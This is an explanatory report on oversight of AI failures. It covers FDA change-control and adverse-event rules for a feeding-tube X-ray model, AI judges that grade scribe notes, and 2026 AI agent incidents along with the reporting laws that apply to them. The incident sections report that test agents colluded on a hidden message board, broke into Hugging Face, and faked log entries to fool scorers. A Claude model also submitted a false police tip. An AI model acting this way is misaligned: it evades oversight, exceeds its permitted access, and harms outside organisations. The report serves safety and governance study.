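One hypothetical device in the FDA's 2024 edition analyzes chest X-rays of hospital patients who have a feeding tube. If the tube seems to be in the wrong place, the software moves the X-ray up the radiologist's queue.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. For this device, the company wants to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to work with more kinds of X-ray machine. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The description should also state how often updates will come, whether they install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same one. In the FDA's example, the company later trains the model to spot collapsed lungs too. Even though the model does this just as accurately, the company needs a new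 application because the plan did not include that change.

The second part is the modification protocol, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. Developers must not have access to the test images, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training images. The protocol sets the acceptance criteria in advance and requires comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Without the comparison with the original, small losses could add up. If each update were allowed to miss 2 percentage points more tubes than the one before, five updates could raise the miss rate by 10 points without breaking the rule.

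In the impact assessment, the last part of the plan, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, explains how the tests address the risks, and considers the effect of making all the changes together.

The guidance is not binding, but companies must follow an authorised plan. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

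### A retrained model that breaks one limit

Suppose the company retrains its feeding-tube model and tests it on 10,000 X-rays, 1,000 of which show a misplaced tube. The plan set the limits before the test. All the figures here, including the limits, are invented.

| Measure | Current version | Retrained version | Limit | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes missed, all patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 8% | Yes |
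| Misplaced tubes missed, adults | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 12% | Yes |
| Misplaced tubes missed, children | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 12% | No |
| Correctly placed tubes flagged | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 630 of 9,000 (7%) | 8% | Yes |

Retraining raises the share of X-rays that the model judges correctly from 90 to 93 percent, which a launch memo could truthfully report as an improvement. But the model now misses more misplaced tubes in children. According to the FDA's 2024 edition, the protocol should commit the company to recording such a failure and to not making the change if it cannot resolve the failure.

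Stopping the update withholds a version that, on the test set, caught 40 more misplaced tubes in adults and 10 fewer in children. A company could reasonably argue that this version is better for patients overall, but children would be worse off, and a company allowed to weigh such trade-offs after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to go ahead. It can instead retrain the model with more X-rays of children, or ask the FDA to authorise the new version for adults only. Raising the limit to 16 percent would generally need a new application, because it changes the authorised plan.

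The company might also object that the result for children could be due to chance. With 30 misses in 200 cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 21 percent, so the true rate could be below 12 percent. The plan should therefore state in advance whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of the interval. If it applies to the upper end, the model could miss at most 14 of the 200 cases. The current version missed 20, so it would fail too. This stricter rule is only workable for a small group of patients if the test set is larger.

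In an appendix to the 2024 edition, the FDA lists questions that a company may need to answer about its tests, including which high-risk groups need separate evaluation and whether the main analysis counts every patient or leaves out those whose cases broke the test's rules. Leaving patients out can change the result, just as METR's choice of how to count cheating can.

### What the FDA sees of failed changes

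If the retrained version fails, the company keeps the record in its own quality system. Under the 2024 edition, the company's next application to the FDA about the device should summarise the changes it has made under the plan, so the summary omits those that failed. FDA inspectors can get the failure records during a visit, but only if they think to ask for them.

The public learns even less. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements. It advises against labels that describe changes not in the available version, because they could confuse users. Doctors can therefore find out what standard an update had to meet, but not how many earlier attempts failed to meet it.

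The number of attempts matters even when the limits are fixed. Suppose a company keeps producing retrained versions that are not good enough, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the company uses the same test images each time, the results are not independent and that chance is lower, but the developers may learn which changes improve results on those particular images. In its appendix, the FDA asks how a company will prevent this. As a further safeguard, companies could report the number of failed attempts with each successful update.

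The 2024 edition also lets a company repeat a test if it investigates the failure and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, for example, someone mislabelled eight of the X-rays. But checking only the failures would favour the model, just as it would with test runs excluded for technical faults. The company should recheck every label, using people who do not know the model's answers.

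### How adverse events reach the FDA

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out separate duties for companies and hospitals to report harm once a device is in use. Each reporting deadline runs from the day the company or hospital becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
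| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
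| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A manufacturer must report if its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, whether or not anyone has proved that it did. But hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, even dangerous ones, and doctors' offices are exempt from the reporting rules for facilities. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

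The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page.

Reports about AI are hard to pick out in adverse event databases. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) planned a review covering the United States, Britain and Australia. They planned to search MAUDE, the US database, for each device on the FDA's list of AI devices. Australia's database has no search term for AI, so they would search for "software" and sort the results by hand. Britain's public site contains companies' notices about corrective actions, which may follow an adverse event but are not reports of one.

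Many device reports are also incomplete. Kale and colleagues point out that a report may not identify who filed it or include the patient's final outcome. Before starting their search, they predicted that they would find few reports of AI harms, and especially few of indirect harms.

Even a full count would be hard to interpret. If most reports concerned a handful of devices, those devices might be unusually dangerous, very widely used, or made by companies that follow up every complaint. MAUDE does not give the number of times each device was used, just as NHTSA's crash data does not give the number of miles driven.

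### Why a wrong output seldom becomes a report

Errors by the feeding-tube software can go unreported. When it misses a misplaced tube, the X-ray stays in its ordinary place in the queue. A radiologist usually finds the problem later, and if the patient has not been harmed, the hospital does not have to report the error. If the delay does harm the patient, staff may blame a busy night or the patient's illness, and may not know that the software had analyzed the X-ray.

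Suppose the software misses 1,000 misplaced tubes. Radiologists find 900 of them before serious harm occurs, but the other 100 patients are seriously harmed. Staff suspect the software in 10 of those cases and report 5, so the database contains five reports. If a second device made the same errors in hospitals that traced and reported every injury, it would have 100 reports and look 20 times as dangerous. A device may therefore have few reports because hospitals fail to trace or report injuries, rather than because it is safe.

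A model's failure to detect a misplaced tube may not count as a malfunction. If the FDA authorised a model that misses 10 percent of misplaced tubes, one more miss is consistent with its specification. A dangerous pattern, such as a high miss rate in children, becomes visible only when someone counts many cases.

Harm from medical devices also goes unreported for more general reasons. Kale and colleagues list staff not connecting the harm with a device, staff not knowing how to report it, and a common habit of not reporting. Published drug trials leave out many adverse events too, but the researchers had at least recorded them, whereas a hospital that never suspects the software has no such record to uncover later.

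The FDA recognises part of this problem in its appendix, where it asks how a company will track wrong diagnoses that are at least partly due to its device but do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. Tracking these errors would be fairly easy for the feeding-tube software, since a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. The hospital could compare those readings with the software's output and count the misses without waiting for anyone to file a report.

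*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews a related method used in clinical laboratories, in which software monitors patients' test results for a shift that might mean an instrument has gone wrong. In one study of tumour markers, a neural network cut the number of results affected before detection by an average of 62 percent compared with traditional monitoring, at the same target rate of false alarms. But a different mix of patients can also shift the results, so someone still has to investigate each alarm.

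### Corrective and preventive action

When a company learns of a failure, medical quality rules require it to address the cause as well as make the repair. Corrective action removes the cause of a failure that has happened, while preventive action does so for one that could happen. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies manage quality, since 2 February 2026. Maven Profserv's *FDA QMSR 2026 ISO 13485 Changes*, a consultancy's guide, says the FDA's expectations include a thorough investigation, root cause analysis and proof that the action worked.

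Suppose an updated version of the feeding-tube software is in use, and three children's hospitals complain that it often leaves urgent X-rays at the back of the queue. The company must first evaluate whether each complaint describes an event it has to report to the FDA. It then has to find the cause. A useful investigation might find that children's wards use portable X-ray machines and that the training data contained few images from them, whereas "the model missed some tubes" would only restate the complaint.

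Going back to the previous version limits the harm immediately but does not fix the cause. To do that, the company collects images from portable machines, retrains the model and tests it under the authorised plan. It also looks for other machines and patient groups with little training data before complaints about them arrive.

The company then has to verify that the correction worked in ordinary use, and an absence of new complaints is poor evidence that it did. Suppose the correction had no effect, the software missed another 100 tubes over the next three months, and only five misses in 1,000 led to a report. The chance of the company receiving no reports would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. Comparing the software's output with the radiologists' readings would be a much better check.

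Managers need to know the result too, because they can assign more staff or withdraw the product. In *QMSR Changes and What to Expect*, the compliance firm Global Key Solutions expects inspectors to check whether companies report problems to management and complete the corrective action they begin.

The new rules also let the FDA read companies' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules exempted. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live* explains that a company might not audit itself thoroughly, or write down what it found, if the FDA could use the audit to find all its faults. The exemption protected only the candid discussion, since inspectors could already see the corrective actions that followed from an audit.

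The FDA argues that the change adds no burden, because companies already have to give these documents to other regulators. That argument does not address whether companies will put less detail in their audits now that the FDA can read them, which FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026) treats as an open question. Outside auditors for ISO 13485 have long had access to the same records, which is some reassurance, though the FDA can punish a company more severely than an auditor can. If audits record fewer faults, the reason could be better products or more cautious writing.

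The FDA's position was not entirely clear at first. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) notes that an older policy against reviewing audit reports in routine inspections was still marked as current on the agency's website the day after the new rules took effect.

### Random review of cases an AI judge passed

Comparing software with a radiologist's reading works only if a person reads every case. Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Clinicians cannot check all those notes against what was said, so companies use AI judges to grade the notes. Clinicians can then review the notes a judge flags, but this review misses failures in the notes it does not flag.

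In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) propose that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases the AI judge did not flag. Their example is a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If nobody told the judge to look for follow-up instructions, it may give the note a good score. Telling it to check for completeness may not be enough. They cite a study in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed.

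A judge's overall agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine 100 notes, five of them unsafe, and two judges that each agree with clinicians on 95. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but wrongly flags five safe ones. The second judge is far more useful.

A random sample of unflagged notes lets a team estimate how many unsafe notes the judge has missed. Suppose a scribe writes 10,000 notes a week, the judge flags 200, and clinicians find that 150 of those are unsafe. Counting only these would put the unsafe rate at 1.5 percent. Clinicians then read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged notes, chosen at random, and find six unsafe ones, or 2 percent. This implies about 196 more unsafe notes that week, with a 95 percent interval from about 70 to 420, so the judge has probably caught fewer than half of the unsafe notes. If the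 clinicians had found none in the 300, the judge could still have missed close to 100.

The reviewers should not know what the judge decided. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. They also recommend sampling cases where the judge and a clinician agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Companies should report targeted checks of high-risk cases separately, because those cases cannot be used to estimate the failure rate among ordinary notes.

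Random review matters more when a company uses the AI judge to choose between new versions of its software. A version may score well because the judge overlooks its errors, so scores can improve while the notes get worse. For updates under a predetermined change control plan, Abou Mrad and colleagues want companies to document an independent clinical evaluation. Clinicians would compare the old and new versions on unseen cases, without knowing which was which, and check the results against limits set in advance. The FDA's guidance on these plans requires separate test data but sets no standard for how accurate an AI judge must be.

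Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown these requirements to be practical, and 19 of their 66 references are preprints. Random review would also take time away from patients. At five minutes a note, reading 300 notes a week takes 25 hours. But current practice could be much better. In a review they cite of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 studies had no human expert check the judge.

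## The AI agent incidents of 2026: late discovery, disclosure and the law

Developers cannot report failures they have not noticed. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted on outside organisations' computer systems during training or testing, and some developers took months to find out. Four incidents show how long it could take for the affected organisations, and then the public, to hear about it.

- In May, Google's Gemini breached three companies.
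- On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency.
- In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.
- On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a public web form.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | Known total |
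|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About four months from the event to Google's confirmation |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 84 days from the event to notice (10 September) |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 8 days (19 July) | 1 day (20 July) | 1 day (21 July) | 10 days |
| Philadelphia police, 18 July | 72 days (28 September) | 9 days (7 October) | 2 days (9 October) | 83 days |

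The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the Philadelphia dates mostly from the police, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The evidence for the Google and Medicare delays is weaker. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives a single figure for each.

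In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A law requiring Anthropic to report the tip within 15 days of discovery would have had no effect, because the company did so in nine. Such a deadline also gives a developer little reason to search its old transcripts, since it applies only to the incidents the developer finds.

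Late discovery can also mean that evidence is lost. TechRadar notes that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. With that limit, Services Australia would have had six days left to save its own record of the breach, and the three companies that Gemini breached may have had no time at all.

The tip did little harm because the police website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. Anthropic was lucky that this happened. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the company had told Claude not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

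The Hugging Face incident has the shortest delays in the table, partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised that the attackers were probably its own agents only on 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials.

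### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The eight days run from the attack to the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not described |
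| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |

Agents were back on the public internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders of incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed, or did not see why it mattered. The responders who investigated the June alert knew about the board.

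These warnings look clearer in hindsight. A large company gets many security alerts, and OpenAI does not say how many its responders handled that month, so outsiders cannot tell how much the June alert stood out. The response to the 5 July discovery is harder to excuse, because agents under test had taken control of the company's own software. Whoever approved resuming the evaluations two days later may not have known that the agents were communicating.

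### Two investigations of the same breach

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI's staff, with outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike | Three people, who spent six days at OpenAI |
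| Evidence | Its own systems, and reviews of millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Period | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To find the answers to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
| Faked records | No observed attempt changed the logs that graders and monitors ultimately saw | Faked entries in about 7 percent of transcripts, all on a small scale |
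| Main gap | How staff handled the warnings | OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned fixes |

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Both reports link this to tasks that could not be done as intended. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed.

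The reports disagree about why hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got them, and wanted to find a way to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

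The difference matters for prevention, because a developer can stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers out of reach, but that would not have stopped agents that already had them. The account by Wijk and colleagues seems stronger on motive, since it follows the agents' messages and reasoning step by step. OpenAI has better evidence on how the behaviour arose. It found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and were sometimes rewarded for it. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour.

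Wijk and colleagues describe the faked records as obvious tests. The findings on these records are compatible if the fakes left the underlying logs intact, but the investigators could not rule out that some agents had later edited or deleted logs.

An unusual weakness of their report is that it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave Sol much of the work. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

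The investigators were also not fully independent of OpenAI. They took no payment, but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

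Wijk and colleagues could have looked at events from 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. An approver would most want to know why the evaluation continued after 27 June, whether it was reasonable to restart it on 7 July, and whether the fixes will work. Neither report answers these questions independently. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour back to training and test the developer's planned fixes.

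### What the law required

No general US law required OpenAI to disclose the breach. As CNA explained in September 2026, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data is leaked. But a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if the behaviour harmed no consumers or investors and exposed no data.

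Some newer laws and bills deal with AI developers directly.

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline | Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Disputed scope, but OpenAI notified the authorities |
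| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | Not in force at the time |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in Congress | 7 days | Probably, if the government had designated the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | "Timely", in its sponsor's words | Unclear |

California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

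GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. It does not give their reasons, but the law's definition suggests why. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law uses that term only for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

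The closest fit is the law's clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The agents tried to fake records of what they had done. But the clause excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The state could have argued that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that this does not make a catastrophe much more likely. Someone who thinks that deception led to the attack on Hugging Face could reasonably disagree.

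OpenAI published its first account two days after the alert, so it would easily have met the 15-day deadline. A lower threshold would have made the report compulsory but would not have made OpenAI publish it sooner.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But it defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, not models, so a company could argue that it need not report some incidents involving its models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues against relying only on that wording, because the reports are meant to inform governments about risks that companies understand better. The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10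 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI gives no date for the notice, so it is unclear from its account whether the notice would have met the code's deadlines. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with each other.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) mainly criticize the act for deciding which models to cover by the money and computing power spent on training. They would rather consider how independently an agent works, what tools it has and where it is used. The Philadelphia tip supports their view, since it came from one of Anthropic's smaller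 models with access to a web browser. Matias and Zhang also warn that no standards exist for describing AI incidents, and that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering what happened in July. Developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about models that try to evade human oversight, even if nobody was harmed, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. However, the duty would cover only models the department had designated, and OpenAI's main model in the attack was an internal prototype.

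The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to report safety incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The bill was still in committee when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe Congress's plans for AI as unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

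**The White House.** In October Anthropic disclosed several more incidents, including one in which a model had filed visa applications on a live government website. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for this (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Federal agencies then issued guidance on incident response, but it is voluntary. Requiring immediate disclosure would also not have shortened the 72 days it took Anthropic to learn of the false tip.

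### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, published its proposals on 18 September. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. require reports of near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
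3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which Hugging Face could not do on 16 July;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly from some legal consequences;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and make sure the whole industry hears the lessons.

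The alerts of 27 June and 5 July show both the value and the limits of the first proposal. If California had required near-miss reports within 15 days, the report on the first alert would have been due on 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way. The second would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out what had happened. Reports on that schedule could have warned other developers, but they would probably not have protected Hugging Face. With a 72-hour deadline, the first report would have been due on 30 June. A duty to report might also have helped inside OpenAI, because someone senior would have had to read each report before it was sent.

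The second proposal matters because developers often switch off some safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do without them. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in products could cut its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about its products, but a law limited to released products would miss the setting where such behaviour is most likely.

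An independent investigation under the third proposal would need legal powers, not just an invitation. Wijk and colleagues could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves, and they had agreed on seven questions in advance. An investigator with legal powers could have followed the evidence back to the staff who were on call on 27 June.

### Limited immunity in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

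The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports, under what is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends below the assigned altitude, without hitting anything. The pilot sends NASA a report, and NASA removes the names and other identifying details before sharing it. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar data, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if all these conditions hold:

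- the pilot broke the rule by accident;
- the event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the event, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.

The protection is therefore narrow. It covers the penalty but not the finding, and it does not apply to a pilot who causes a crash. The words "should have known" are especially relevant to AI developers, because under that wording a company could not gain time by leaving its transcripts unread.

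A similar rule for AI would probably have protected an early report about OpenAI's June alert, when no outside company had yet been attacked. It would not have protected a report about the breach of Hugging Face, which corresponds to an accident. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered the Philadelphia tip, which was unintended and did little harm. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it, but one could argue that the company should have found it in July.

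IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes safe harbours to overcome developers' fear of liability. For voluntary schemes, it suggests a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

Two features of aviation do not apply well to AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a report of an unusual incident may identify the company even without its name. Pilots also have a personal reason to care about safety because they are on the plane, whereas a developer's agents mostly put other people at risk.

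### Objections to wider reporting

Candid reports create legal exposure. Hoefer notes that a report explaining what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to another developer. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, although its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the breach. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH.

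In US lawsuits for damages over an air crash, the National Transportation Safety Board's own report, with its conclusions about the cause, is not admissible, but plaintiffs can generally use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar compromise for AI would let engineers write "we should have stopped the test on 27 June" with less fear, while Hugging Face could still prove what the agents did and claim compensation.

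Another objection is that regulators could receive more minor reports than they can handle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts anything that could have caused harm as a near miss. Taken literally, that might include every attempt by an agent to access a system it is blocked from. If one run in 10,000 contained such an attempt, a developer with 10 million runs a year would file 1,000 reports. It would also be unclear whether 1,200 agents on one message board should count as one near miss or 1,200.

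The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time. Too many reports would make that harder. In aviation, NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and its analysts screen them and fully analyze only some. AI developers could similarly file a full report when an agent gets past a safeguard, and a yearly count of the attempts that safeguards stopped. The count should come with the number of runs.

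The strongest objection to immunity is that it weakens accountability. A company could skimp on safeguards, then report the resulting near misses to avoid penalties. The aviation rule guards against this by denying protection to anyone with a violation in the past five years. That may be too strict for a developer that runs millions of tests, because it would soon lose protection and with it any reason to report. A regulator could instead withdraw protection when a failure recurs after the company has claimed to have fixed it.

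If incident reports are confidential and go only to a government office, the public may know less than it does now, when companies publish at least some incidents themselves. An office that depends on companies' goodwill may also be tempted to soften its findings. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. A company could then earn some protection by reporting early, but people outside it could still report what it left out.

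### Why incident counts cannot rank developers

The best-known public registry of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, has more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems in use, but does not systematically track near misses. The company with the fewest entries in a registry is not necessarily the safest.

The number of published incidents depends on how many runs a company's agents make, what share of those runs go wrong, what share of the incidents are found by the company or someone else, and what share of those are published. Only the share of runs that go wrong measures how dangerous the agents are. The two companies below are invented.

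| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 million | 10 million |
| True incidents per million runs | 1 | 5 |
| True incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Share found | 60% | 20% |
| Share of those published | 100% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 60 | 5 |
| Published incidents per million runs | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Company B's agents are five times as dangerous per run, yet it has one twelfth as many entries in the registry. Dividing entries by the number of runs removes most of the error, but B still looks slightly safer because it searches less for incidents and publishes less of what it finds. Ranking companies this way would reward B for both practices.

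A company that never searched for incidents could truthfully report that it knew of none. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody had noticed them before the search. Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

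Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The real uncertainty is larger because the incidents had a common cause. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet.

The denominator should also include only runs in which the incident could have happened. Dividing the same three incidents by 481 million transcripts would give one in 160 million, a rate about 3,400 times lower. That would be misleading if most of those transcripts came from runs in which the agent could not reach the internet.

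Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. TechRadar reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, while the author's own tally of lab reports and documented cases was probably over 80. A registry can therefore show that a kind of failure exists and suggest what to test for. Comparing developers would also require the number of relevant runs, a common definition, and an estimate of how many incidents each developer's search misses. A developer could estimate how many it misses by hiding staged incidents among its transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

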